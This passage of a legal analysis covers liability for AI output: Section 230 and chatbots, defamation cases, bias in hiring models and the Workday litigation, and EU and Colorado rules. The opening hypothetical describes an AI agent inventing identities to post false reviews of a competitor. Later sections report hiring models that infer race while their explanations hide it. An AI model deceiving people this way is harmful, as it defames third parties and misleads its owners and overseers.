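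Most people who use agents have no security team. Suppose the owner of a small shop asks an agent to improve the shop's ratings, and the agent posts false reviews of a competitor under invented names. The owner should have checked what the agent was posting, and could have given it access only to the shop's own accounts. But if the developer knew from its tests that the model sometimes invents identities to finish a difficult task, and never told its customers, the owner had little reason to expect false identities. The competitor should be able to sue both the owner and the developer, and a court could divide the loss according to what each knew and could have prevented.

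## Platform immunity and AI output

If a rival's AI agent posts false reviews of a shop, the shopkeeper can sue the rival and perhaps the agent's developer. In the United States, she usually can't sue the website that displays the reviews, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) protects online services from most claims over what other people write on them. OpenAI has invoked Section 230 in *Raine*, although its own model wrote the replies in that case.

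### What Section 230 protects

Section 230 forbids courts to treat an online service or its users as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. A person or company counts as a provider if it is responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A company can therefore be protected for some of the text on a page but not the rest. For example, a newspaper is legally responsible for the articles on its website but not for readers' comments. The law doesn't block federal prosecutions or federal copyright and trademark claims, and in 2018 Congress added an exception for some sex trafficking claims.

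Congress passed Section 230 in response to two New York cases. In 1991 a federal judge held that CompuServe was not liable for defamation in a forum whose contents it had not reviewed. In 1995 a state judge held that its competitor Prodigy could be liable for an anonymous post, partly because Prodigy screened its message boards. So a service that tried to remove abuse ran a greater legal risk than one that ignored it. Representatives Chris Cox and Ron Wyden wrote the law to remove that risk.

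A website with millions of posts can't check which are true. If it became liable as soon as somebody complained, it would be safest to delete whatever people complained about, and a restaurant could get rid of an honest review by threatening to sue. The immunity also ends weak cases early, which Masnick (2026), writing for the website Techdirt, considers the main reason it matters. A small forum that would have to spend $200,000 on lawyers to win a case might be better off deleting the post.

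Early dismissal has become less certain. In August 2026 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, ruled that Section 230 is a defence against liability and not a right to avoid being sued. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* that Meta therefore couldn't immediately appeal a lower court's refusal to apply Section 230, and 2,400 lawsuits over social media addiction went ahead. Cope (2026) warns in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that small services will face the same long lawsuits as Meta.

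The immunity can be hard on victims. In 1995 an anonymous AOL user advertised T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing, and gave the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them. Zeran complained to AOL, but more advertisements appeared, and at one point he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. He never found out who had posted the advertisements, and a federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected AOL even after he had complained.

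Someone defamed by a user's post on a platform can at least try to find the person who wrote it. When a chatbot invents an accusation, there is usually no other author, so immunity for the developer would leave the victim with nobody to sue.

### The comparison with a search engine

A developer could argue that it is like a search engine because the user decides what to ask, the model builds its reply from patterns in other people's writing, and the developer only hosts the software. A developer liable for its model's answers might also make the model refuse lawful questions, just as a website liable for its users' posts might delete lawful ones. That worry is reasonable, but Section 230 depends on who provided the information, so the comparison with a search engine has to be accurate.

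An AI model usually chooses the wording of its output, even when a user's prompt sets the topic. In *Bouck v. Meta Platforms* (2026), investors sued Meta over fraudulent advertisements for a Chinese penny stock, alleging that scammers had made them with Meta's generative AI tool. A Reuters journalist had tested the tool by asking for an advertisement about making 10% weekly returns. The tool added its own lines, including "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and a promise of steady income from a "proven system". Judge Seeborg, who is also hearing the Lyons case against OpenAI, accepted that the scammers had inspired such language but said it "is still the creation of Meta". He refused to dismiss the case under Section 230, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026).

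Sometimes the user supplies the harmful part. If someone tells a model to write that a named neighbour is a thief, the accusation comes from the user, and the model only turns it into a sentence.

Whether a harmful statement was already in the source matters more than the fact that models recombine other people's text, which human authors also do. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a Google search result ran together fragments of two neighbouring entries in a list of court cases, placing a man's name beside the words "indecency with a child". An appeals court held that Section 230 protected Google, which had automatically shortened text written by others. In *Henderson v. The Source for Public Data* (2022), another appeals court refused to protect a company whose own processing of public records had allegedly introduced the errors. Villanueva (2026), in *Section 230 After '@Grok Is This True?'*,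 considers *Henderson* the more instructive comparison for a chatbot's answers.

Goldman (2026), in *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, reports that a judge also treated the data company LiveRamp as responsible for dossiers it sold about individuals. Goldman criticizes the court's statement that a company loses immunity if it "shapes" the content. That test seems too loose, since almost any website shapes what it displays, but a chatbot usually does much more than arrange other people's sentences.

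The premise that an AI company only hosts information provided by others is weakest for companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, which train the model and publish long documents about how they want it to behave. A model is not a person or a company, so it can't be the "other" party that provided the information. A cloud company that only rents out computers for customers to run their own models has a much better claim to be a host.

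### A quotation, a summary and personal advice

Courts usually ask whether a company contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful. The leading case concerned Roommates.com, a site for people seeking shared housing. It required users to answer discriminatory questions, so it had no immunity for the resulting parts of their profiles. It kept its immunity for what users wrote in an open comments box, because it hadn't told them what to write there.

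Suppose a user asks a chatbot what the local newspaper reported about a councillor, and the chatbot quotes a false sentence from the article, with a link to the source. The developer has a strong claim to immunity because the newspaper wrote the sentence. The chatbot only selected it, and selecting other people's words is an ordinary part of publishing. The developer would have no such claim if the chatbot had invented the quotation.

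A summary is harder to classify. If it accurately paraphrases the newspaper's false accusation, the accusation still came from the newspaper, even though the model wrote the sentence. A court should probably protect the developer, though the councillor could cite the words "in whole or in part" to argue otherwise. If the article said that a jury had acquitted the councillor of fraud but the summary reported a conviction, the model introduced the falsehood, and *Henderson* suggests that Section 230 wouldn't apply.

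Advice written for one person is the AI output least like content that a platform hosts for others. When the man in hospital asked about his dose, the AI may have taken some facts from medical websites, but it wrote a new recommendation for a patient with his kidney trouble.

A company that loses Section 230 immunity can still win the case. The investors in *Bouck* avoided Section 230 by alleging that Meta helped write false statements, but Seeborg dismissed the case in June 2026 because a federal law bars this kind of class action under state law when false statements led people to buy securities. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, observes that claimants often get past the immunity but fail on the rest of their claim.

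### From content to design in the social media cases

Social media companies have a better claim to Section 230 immunity than AI developers do, because users write the posts. So plaintiffs have sued over how the companies designed their services. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the parents of boys who died in a high-speed car crash sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. The Ninth Circuit let the case proceed because Snap had designed the filter and the claim didn't depend on anything a user had posted.

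In October 2023 Judge Carolyn Kuhl applied similar reasoning to coordinated lawsuits in Los Angeles against Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube. Young users alleged that features such as endless scrolling had made them addicted. Kuhl rejected the product liability claims, ruling that the platforms were not products. But she let a negligence claim proceed, along with a claim that Meta had concealed the risks, because the alleged harm came from features that affected users regardless of which posts they saw.

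One of those users, known as K.G.M., said that she became addicted as a child. The companies asked Kuhl to end the case before trial, and Meta argued that endless scrolling had merely led K.G.M. to other people's content. Kuhl refused in November 2025, writing that a jury had to decide whether the features or the content had caused the harm (*P.F. v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, Los Angeles County Superior Court, 2025). In March 2026 the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded K.G.M. $6 million.

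Meta then argued that she was addicted to third-party content, not to the platforms themselves, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. This objection has some force, since nobody would keep scrolling without content. But if courts accepted it, a platform could hardly ever be liable for its design, because every feature of a social network operates on posts. Kuhl upheld the verdict in June, and both companies had appealed by mid-July, as ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reported.

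New Mexico sued Meta over the design of its apps and over the company's own statements, which the state said misled the public about how safe the apps were for children. In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law and imposed $375 million in civil penalties. Meta said it would appeal. In April the highest court in Massachusetts rejected Meta's immunity defence in a similar suit over Instagram, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta*.

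Meta faced another trial in August, in which four states sought $1.4 trillion. On 26 August it agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories, according to News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026). It also agreed to change Instagram and Facebook, and Meta (2026) called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures. The sum shows that Meta took the risk of losing seriously, but a settlement creates no precedent on Section 230.

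Companies have also won some of these cases. On the day he allowed *Bouck* to proceed, Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), a companion case by financial advisers whose names and faces scammers had used in advertisements. He explained that the advisers accused Meta only of amplifying the advertisements, not of helping to create them, and allowed them to amend their complaint. Google won a similar dismissal over fraudulent apps in its app store, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*. A federal court in New York dismissed another social media claim for lack of a physical injury, a reason that doesn't depend on Section 230.

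The distinction between content and design matters less under Section 230 when the defendant runs a chatbot. A social media company can say that its users wrote the content, so claimants have to identify something the company did itself. A chatbot's developer built the features and also trained the model that wrote the replies.

### What courts have decided about chatbots

Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, writes that courts have rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots. The best-known rulings don't support this:

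| Case | Source of the disputed content | Ruling on Section 230 |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Chatbot | None. The company did not raise it |
| *Walters v. OpenAI* | Chatbot | None. The judge applied defamation law |
| *Starbuck v. Google* | Chatbot | None. Google sought dismissal on other grounds |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | Chatbot | None yet. OpenAI has raised it |
| *Bouck v. Meta* | AI tool for advertisers | Defence refused at an early stage. Case later dismissed |
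| *Suddeth v. Meta* | Scammers, with Meta amplifying their advertisements | Most claims barred |

*Bouck* comes closest to a ruling against immunity for AI output, but it concerned an advertising tool, and Judge Seeborg had to assume that the investors' allegations were true. No court had explicitly extended the immunity to generative AI either, according to Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot*.

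There are good reasons to expect developers to lose if they claim immunity under Section 230. A commentator quoted by Fortune (2025) took Character Technologies' silence about the law as a sign that companies doubt the defence, though the silence might have been tactical. Cox, who co-wrote the law, says it doesn't cover chatbots, according to Reason. His opinion is useful evidence of what Congress meant, but courts don't have to follow it.

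A proposed class action over sexualised images produced by xAI's chatbot Grok could provide another test. Four people have brought the case, but KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* describes a dispute over whether to pause it while xAI tries to move it to Texas.

### The free speech defence

A developer that can't attribute a model's words to anyone else may defend them as its own speech. The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to punish speech, including through damages in private lawsuits. Unlike Section 230, it can protect a company's own words. The two defences conflict because a developer that stresses how carefully it shaped its model's replies will find it harder to argue that somebody else provided them.

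In *Garcia*, the judge said she was not prepared, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Developers could reply that users have a right to receive information, whether a person or a machine composes it. This argument is serious because a government that could freely punish developers for chatbot answers about its failings would restrict what people can learn, even if no human had written those answers.

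But the First Amendment doesn't protect all harmful speech. People can still sue for fraud and, within limits, for defamation. In *Weirum*, the radio station also argued that its broadcasts were protected speech, and the court replied that the Constitution doesn't excuse causing physical injury with words. Kuhl rejected Meta's free speech argument because endless scrolling was unlike an editor's choice of what to print. In August 2026 another federal judge refused to block a California law that restricts addictive feeds for children. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* concludes that companies that lose Section 230 protection for their own features may not get First Amendment protection instead.

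*Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) would be a more difficult precedent for the man in hospital. In that case, two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate a poisonous species and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that the publisher was not liable, because the ideas in a book are not a product and a publisher has no duty to check them. OpenAI could argue that the same reasoning applies to a wrong dose in a chatbot's reply.

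The publisher in *Winter* had neither written nor edited the book, and the book gave every reader the same information. A chatbot that recommends a dose based on one patient's kidney function is closer to a pharmacist, who can be liable for careless advice even though the advice is only words. The court in *Winter* also suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might count as a product.

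### Walters v. OpenAI and the effect of warnings

Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. The journalist had asked for a summary of a lawsuit that had nothing to do with Walters. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

OpenAI's warnings made it less likely that a reasonable reader would take the reply as fact, especially as ChatGPT had also said that it couldn't open the link to the lawsuit. The journalist soon established that the accusation was false, and never published it. The warnings also counted against the claim that OpenAI was at fault. Walters argued that the company had sold ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it made things up, but he had no evidence that anyone there could have known this particular answer would probably be false.

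The decision was reasonable on those facts because the journalist had the means to check the answer and good reason to doubt it. A landlord who asks about a prospective tenant, and reads that she has a conviction for arson, may let the flat to somebody else without checking. The decision doesn't mean that a warning defeats every defamation claim, and a newspaper couldn't escape liability by printing "may contain errors" at the top of every page.

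In July 2026, a Delaware judge declined to extend *Walters* in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, had sued Google over 22 statements by its AI tools, including false reports of sexual assault and a criminal record. The judge refused to dismiss the case based on Google's warnings, because there was no evidence yet of their wording or who had seen them. Unlike the test in *Walters*, Delaware law also doesn't require proof that readers believed the statements.

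Starbuck says he sent Google's legal department two notices before the tools made the statements he sued over. As a public figure, he must eventually prove that the people responsible knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded the truth. The notices could be strong evidence of this, depending on what they contained and who read them. So far he has had to show only that his account is possible, and some of it is doubtful. For example, he relies on a Google chatbot's own statement that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users.

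Immunity would make the greatest difference in a case like this. Zeran's complaint to AOL didn't help him, because Section 230 protected the company whether or not it knew about the posts. If Section 230 doesn't apply, Starbuck's complaints to Google could win him the case. Google might reply that it can't delete a falsehood from a model as AOL could delete a post. It could block every answer that mentions Starbuck, but that would also suppress accurate information about a public figure. A fairer duty would be to take reasonable steps, such as checking reliable sources before showing an answer that accuses him of a crime.

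### How much protection should remain

Congress could settle the question by changing the law. In 2023 Senator Hawley proposed excluding generative AI from Section 230 immunity, but a blanket exclusion might go too far. A chatbot that accurately quotes a newspaper and links to the article does what search engines have done for decades, and its developer is no better able than a search company to check every article.

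A developer should therefore keep the immunity when its model passes on other people's words without adding anything harmful. Its claim to immunity weakens as the model contributes more, and is weakest when the harm comes from behaviour the developer designed, such as a tendency to agree with a distressed user. No one else provided that behaviour, so the developer would have to defend it under the ordinary rules on negligence, defective products and free speech.

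## Bias: model maker and deployer

The ordinary rules on negligence, defective products and free speech offer little to the rejected job applicant, who suffered no physical injury. She would have to rely on discrimination law. Under the US doctrine of disparate impact, an employer can be liable for a selection method that excludes one group much more often than another, even if nobody intended this, unless the needs of the job justify the method. Developers usually divide responsibility so that they reduce bias in the model and the employer answers for bias in hiring, but people use the word "bias" for several different things.

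### Three meanings of bias

A model has skewed associations if it links a group with certain traits or jobs without good evidence, for example by assuming that a nurse is a woman. It has unequal error rates if it makes more mistakes about one group than another at the same task. A decision has unequal outcomes if members of one group get a job, loan or flat less often than members of another.

Any of these can occur without the others. Suppose a job requires a lorry licence, which 60 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants hold. A tool that has no skewed associations and checks every licence correctly will pass 60 men and 40 women, so the outcomes are unequal. An employer that interviews every applicant will have equal outcomes at that stage, however skewed its model is.

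| Kind of bias | What it takes to measure it | Who can do so |
|---|---|---|
| Skewed associations | The model and a set of questions | The developer, or anyone else with access to the model |
| Unequal error rates | The right answer in each case | Whoever has reliable answers for the task, often nobody in hiring |
| Unequal outcomes | Each applicant's group and result | The employer, if it collects the data |

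Skewed associations are the easiest form of bias to look for. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions* (2025) describes a program that writes questions for a chatbot, scores the answers for bias, and changes the questions to explore areas where bias is more likely. The program can state a person's sex or only imply it with a first name, which is closer to how people talk to chatbots.

Error rates are much harder to measure in hiring. An employer learns how well the people it hired do the job, but not how well the people it rejected would have done it. It therefore can't measure how often its tool wrongly rejects good candidates, which is the error applicants care about.

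*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) divides responsibility similarly. Researchers still know little about how a developer's choices affect fairness once others use its model, so the paper recommends that developers fund research on this and disclose whom they supply. It also recommends that deployers, who are closer to the people affected, run their own rigorous tests.

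### Bias tests in system cards

Anthropic writes in the Claude Sonnet 5 system card that the model performs "similarly to our previous models" on prompts about bias and integrity, among other subjects. In the Claude Opus 4.8 card, it concluded that the model generally did as well as Opus 4.7 or better. Like Google's safety results for Gemini 3.8 Flash, these results only compare each model with earlier ones, so they don't show an employer how biased each model is.

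In an earlier card, Anthropic split its bias tests into two parts, political bias and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ). To test for political bias, Anthropic compares a model's answers to pairs of requests from opposing political sides. It reported in November 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness. This result is useful to a newspaper, but it has little to do with screening CVs.

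BBQ is closer to the applicant's problem. In 2021, researchers at New York University and elsewhere released this set of more than 58,000 multiple-choice questions about stereotypes. In one, a grandfather and his grandson try to book a taxi by phone, and the model must say who was uncomfortable using it. One version gives no further information, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. Another gives the answer, which may contradict the stereotype. The researchers found that models of the time were up to 3.4 percentage points more accurate when the right answer matched a stereotype than when it conflicted with one.

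A good BBQ score shows that a model can avoid an obvious stereotype in a short question with a known answer. Rating a CV is different because it has no answer key and the model has to weigh dozens of details. *HALF* (2025) tries to get closer to real use by testing eight models on 12 datasets chosen to reflect how people deploy them. It gives bias in the most harmful settings three times the weight of bias in news summaries or general chatbots. The paper accepts that these weights are a matter of judgement, but they at least prevent good results in a trivial use from making up for bias in a serious one.

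Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. The caution concerns OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether the model behaves as intended, but it applies equally to bias. The deployer is left to find out whether the model treats applicants for a particular job fairly.

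### An experiment on hiring

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested how much the setting affects bias in language models. They asked models including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to decide which candidates to interview, and varied the race and sex that the candidates' details suggested. Earlier studies had found that a simple instruction not to discriminate could remove the bias.

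That instruction stopped working when Karvonen and Marks made the task more realistic by adding a company's name, a description of its culture from its public careers page, and requirements such as accepting only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed between groups by up to 12%. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. American law protects white and male applicants from discrimination too.

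The models could also infer race from details such as a candidate's college, and their written reasoning gave no sign of it, so a recruiter who read the explanation beside each score would have found nothing wrong.

Karvonen and Marks then located the patterns inside the models that corresponded to race and sex, and neutralised them while the models were running. This usually cut the difference to less than 1%, and always to less than 2.5%. The method requires access to a model's internal workings, which the developer has but a customer using a closed model does not. An employer using an open-weight model could in principle do the same, if it had the engineers.

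The experiment used constructed job applications rather than an employer's hiring records, and newer models may behave differently. It is still good evidence that a model can pass a simple bias test and then discriminate in a setting that resembles a real office. The discrimination depends on both the setting, which the deployer supplies, and the model's own tendency to react to it.

### The same scores with two cut-offs

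In 1978, American agencies adopted a rule of thumb for unequal outcomes. If one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's, they generally treat the gap as evidence of disparate impact, but not as proof. A smaller gap can also be unlawful.

The numbers in this example are invented. A model scores 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, A and B, and the employer interviews everyone who scores above a cut-off.

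| | Group A passes | Group B passes | Ratio of B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower cut-off | 600 (60%) | 510 (51%) | 0.85 |
| Stricter cut-off | 300 (30%) | 210 (21%) | 0.70 |

Both rows have the same model, the same scores and the same gap of nine percentage points, but nine points is a much larger share of 30 than of 60. If the gap stayed at nine points, the ratio would drop below 0.80 once fewer than 45% of group A passed. An employer with a popular job opening could fall below 0.80 just by interviewing fewer people.

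The developer could not have prevented this by testing the model before release, because it didn't know where the employer would set the cut-off. This is the strongest argument for holding the deployer responsible. The employer knew how many people it wanted to interview, could have calculated the ratio in a few minutes, and could have chosen a lower cut-off or read more CVs by hand.

The lower cut-off can also hide bias in the scores themselves. Suppose group B is women, and the model takes five points off anyone whose CV mentions a women's college. An applicant who would have scored 73 gets 68, which is below the cut-off of 70, and the employer sees only the 68. Women's overall selection rate is 0.85 times men's, so the employer passes the four-fifths rule. The model's explanation doesn't reveal the penalty either, because it mentions only her lack of experience.

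The employer could discover the deduction by submitting the same CV twice with different colleges, but it would first have to suspect that the college affects the score. Correcting the deduction is harder, because the employer can't retrain the model, and since 1991 federal law has barred employers from adjusting employment test scores, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race or sex. The employer could lower the cut-off for everyone, but the deduction would still put some women just below the new one. The only real remedies are to stop using the tool or get the developer to fix it.

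### Mobley v. Workday

American courts are now deciding whether a company that supplies a screening tool can be liable to the applicants the tool scores. In *Algorithm as Agent*, Chang (2026) describes how Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through software made by Workday. He got none of them, and the rejections often arrived within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

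Federal employment law covers employers and "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination against Workday but let the disparate-impact claims proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. Employers had allegedly handed part of their hiring to Workday's software, which was "participating in the decisionmaking process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. Lin contrasted this with an employer who uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and remove everyone over 40. The spreadsheet's maker isn't the employer's agent in that case, because the employer made the decision.

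Many tools fall between these cases because they make a recommendation and a recruiter decides. Chang would treat the supplier as an agent if recruiters almost never override the recommendation. This test is based on what recruiters do rather than on the formal human review that developers' policies require, but it also makes a supplier's liability depend on how busy its customers' staff are. A supplier can encourage closer review to some extent, for instance by not advertising how much reading its product saves.

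The agency theory would apply to few developers of general-purpose models. Chang excludes companies that publish a model's weights, because an employer who downloads a model has not delegated anything to them. The theory probably also would not cover a developer that sells access to a software firm that builds the hiring tool, unless the developer had taken on some of the screening itself. So in the applicant's case, the software firm is a more likely defendant than the company that trained the model, even if the skew came from the model.

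Recent federal decisions have given Workday some help. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to federal agencies' readings of ambiguous laws. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which had supported Mobley in court, withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring in January 2025, and a presidential order that April told agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. Chang argues that the agency theory survives these changes because it rests on the words of the statute and the long-established legal meaning of "agent". This seems right, but the age claim has a separate weakness. Workday argues that the federal law on age discrimination doesn't let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims, and two federal appeals courts have agreed with that reading, according to HR Dive.

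The case has grown nonetheless. In May 2025 Lin provisionally let it proceed as a nationwide collective action over age discrimination, for which the plaintiffs had to meet only a "low bar" (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, 2025). Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the period. In June 2026 Lin also allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law, even for people who lived and applied elsewhere, because the plaintiffs alleged that Workday took part in the misconduct from its California headquarters (Miller, *Workday must face nationwide discrimination claims over AI tools*, 2026). She rejected Workday's argument that it could be liable only if the employer was (Duane Morris, *The Class Action Weekly Wire*). Under California law, an agent can be directly liable for its own discrimination.

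On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and not to certify wider classes. It called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Each customer chooses whether to switch on the disputed features and how to configure them. Workday also said that applicants reported the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had used one of the features and nearly 500 that had not. The hearing is on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that Workday's tools discriminated against anyone.

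The comparison between employers is fair because it shows that a rejection through Workday's system is not in itself evidence that an algorithm was responsible. Workday's argument that there is "no evidence" its AI ever scored most of the 15,000 is harder to accept, because an applicant can't tell from a rejection email whether a tool scored her and depends on Workday and the employer to tell her.

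Another lawsuit, filed in January 2026, seeks that information directly. Applicants sued Eightfold, whose software recommends candidates to recruiters, under federal and Californian consumer-reporting laws. The federal law, which Congress wrote with credit files in mind, generally entitles people to see a report about them and dispute its errors. If it covers hiring scores, applicants could find out what the software had recorded about them without first proving discrimination.

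### Separate duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act treats software for screening job applicants as high-risk and divides the duties in advance between the provider, normally the software firm, and the employer. The provider must manage the system's risks, examine its training and test data for bias, write instructions, and design the system so that a person can oversee it. The employer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and tell applicants that it is being used. The employer must also make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative.

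An employer that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants can itself become the provider of a high-risk system, with all the provider's duties. This is reasonable when the developer never offered the chatbot for hiring, but few employers have the staff to test a model's data for bias, and some may not realise that they have taken on these duties.

These duties do not yet apply to hiring tools. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027. The technical standards that companies need in order to comply were still unfinished. Until December 2027, applicants in Europe have to rely on existing discrimination and data protection law.

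The amendments also let providers of high-risk systems use data on applicants' ethnicity when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 4a*). European data protection law generally forbids companies to process this data, but without it they can't check whether their tools treat ethnic groups equally. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the change as an extension of the legal basis for this kind of testing.

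*Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* also requires some deployers, namely public authorities and companies that judge creditworthiness or set insurance prices, to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it. Most private employers are not covered, so nobody has to make this assessment for their job applicants.

### What became of Colorado's law

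In 2024 Colorado became the first American state to pass a comprehensive AI law. It would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but the state repealed it before it took effect. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement that drops that duty, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). The replacement will apply from 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

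The Colorado General Assembly's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), mostly requires companies to disclose information. The developer of a tool sold for important decisions about people must tell deployers the tool's intended uses, its known limits and risks, and the kinds of data it was trained on, and must give them instructions for monitoring and human review. An employer must tell applicants that it uses such a tool. If it rejects an applicant, it has 30 days to explain what part the tool played, and the applicant can ask for a human to reconsider, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

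The reviewer must have the training and authority to overrule the tool, and must look at the underlying evidence rather than default to the tool's output. A recruiter with four hundred scores to approve in a morning would not meet this standard. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 a company will usually get 60 days to correct a violation first.

Applicants can still sue under Colorado's existing discrimination law, and the new act requires the court to divide fault between developer and deployer according to how far each was to blame. Suppose an applicant wins $200,000, and the court puts 70% of the fault on the employer and 30% on the developer. The developer would normally owe her $60,000, and if the employer had gone bankrupt, she could lose the other $140,000. The act also voids contract clauses that make one company cover liability for the other's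 part in the discrimination. The broad indemnity in OpenAI's business terms would therefore fail in such a case if OpenAI had offered its model for use in hiring.

A developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way the developer intended, advertised, configured or agreed to. This limit, like the stated purposes in model cards, suits narrow products better than general-purpose models. The maker of a component has no duties if another company builds it into a hiring tool without the maker's actual knowledge, so a developer that asks its customers what they are building takes on a risk that a competitor can avoid by not asking.

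A further exemption covers chatbots that nobody markets or sets up for such decisions, if a usage policy prohibits using their output to make those decisions. OpenAI's terms for individual users already contain a similar prohibition. Its rules for businesses allow automated hiring decisions with human review, so they probably would not qualify. A developer could therefore reduce its legal exposure by changing a sentence in its policy, even if employers kept using the chatbot as before.

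### Whether the deployer has the information

The argument for holding the employer responsible is that it chose the tool, set the cut-off and rejected the applicant. Constellation Research, a technology analyst firm, calls it "absolutely wrong" to blame the supplier as long as people remain involved in hiring and the supplier has only implemented the employer's own policies. This argument succeeds in the example with two cut-offs.

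It assumes that whoever makes the decision knows, or could find out, what is wrong with it. The women's college example shows how this can fail. The three reasons Reed and colleagues give for gaps in knowledge along the supply chain all apply to hiring. The software firm may know from its own tests that the tool scores some groups lower, but keep the results confidential. The developer may not know that its model infers race from the name of a college. Some biases appear only when components are combined, as when Karvonen and Marks gave a company's description of itself to a model that had seemed fair without it.

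Reed and colleagues also warn against relying on the model's own account of its decisions. A language model will produce a plausible explanation when asked, but the explanation may not reflect how it reached the result. A recruiter given a score of 68 and a paragraph about experience therefore has far less reliable information than a doctor reading a drug label.

Having a recruiter involved may not help much either. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations using simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with unbiased recommendations, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one race, participants followed them up to 90% of the time. Real recruiters might take more care because they are hiring for their own firm, but they would also have less time. Reed and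 colleagues reasonably say that employers are responsible for preventing this rubber-stamping through training and procedures, but training can't teach a recruiter to notice a skew that neither the score nor the explanation reveals.

Developers reply, correctly, that they can't test every use of a general-purpose model and can't see who applies to a customer's vacancies. A developer can't know that 60% of one group and 51% of another passed last week, and even a specialist supplier may lack the necessary data. Workday says its opponents' expert could not analyse age because the records they obtained don't include applicants' ages.

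A developer can test a model for hiring bias without using a customer's applicants. Karvonen and Marks used invented candidates and public careers pages, and found a bias that simpler tests had missed. A developer can't test every use, but hiring is a well-known one, and any large developer could run similar tests for the few sensitive uses its own policy already lists and publish the differences it finds for each.

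A supplier with many customers can also see patterns that a single employer can't. Suppose a small firm passes six of ten male applicants and five of ten female applicants. The ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's is 0.83. If one more woman fails, it drops to 0.67, and the firm can't tell whether this is bias or chance. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software. If some of them shared anonymous records of applicants' sex, race and age, Workday could find a skew that wouldn't show up in any one customer's figures.

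The employer should therefore answer for the cut-off, for the time it gives its recruiters, and for checking its own results. The developer should answer for a skew in the scores if it offered the model for screening or knew that customers were using it that way, and the software firm should answer for whatever it added. When a bias arises only from the combination of what each party did, a court would have to divide the loss among them, as Colorado's law provides. This is difficult with so many parties involved, but a developer that had published its tests could much more easily show that the fault lay elsewhere.

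## Job losses: harm without a wrongdoer

A court can divide a loss between an employer and its suppliers only if at least one of them broke a legal duty to the person who suffered it. The call-centre agent may not be able to prove a breach, because the model works as its developer promised and the employer gave proper notice and pay. The agent is still worse off, perhaps by more than the man who took the wrong dose.

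### Why lost work differs from an injury

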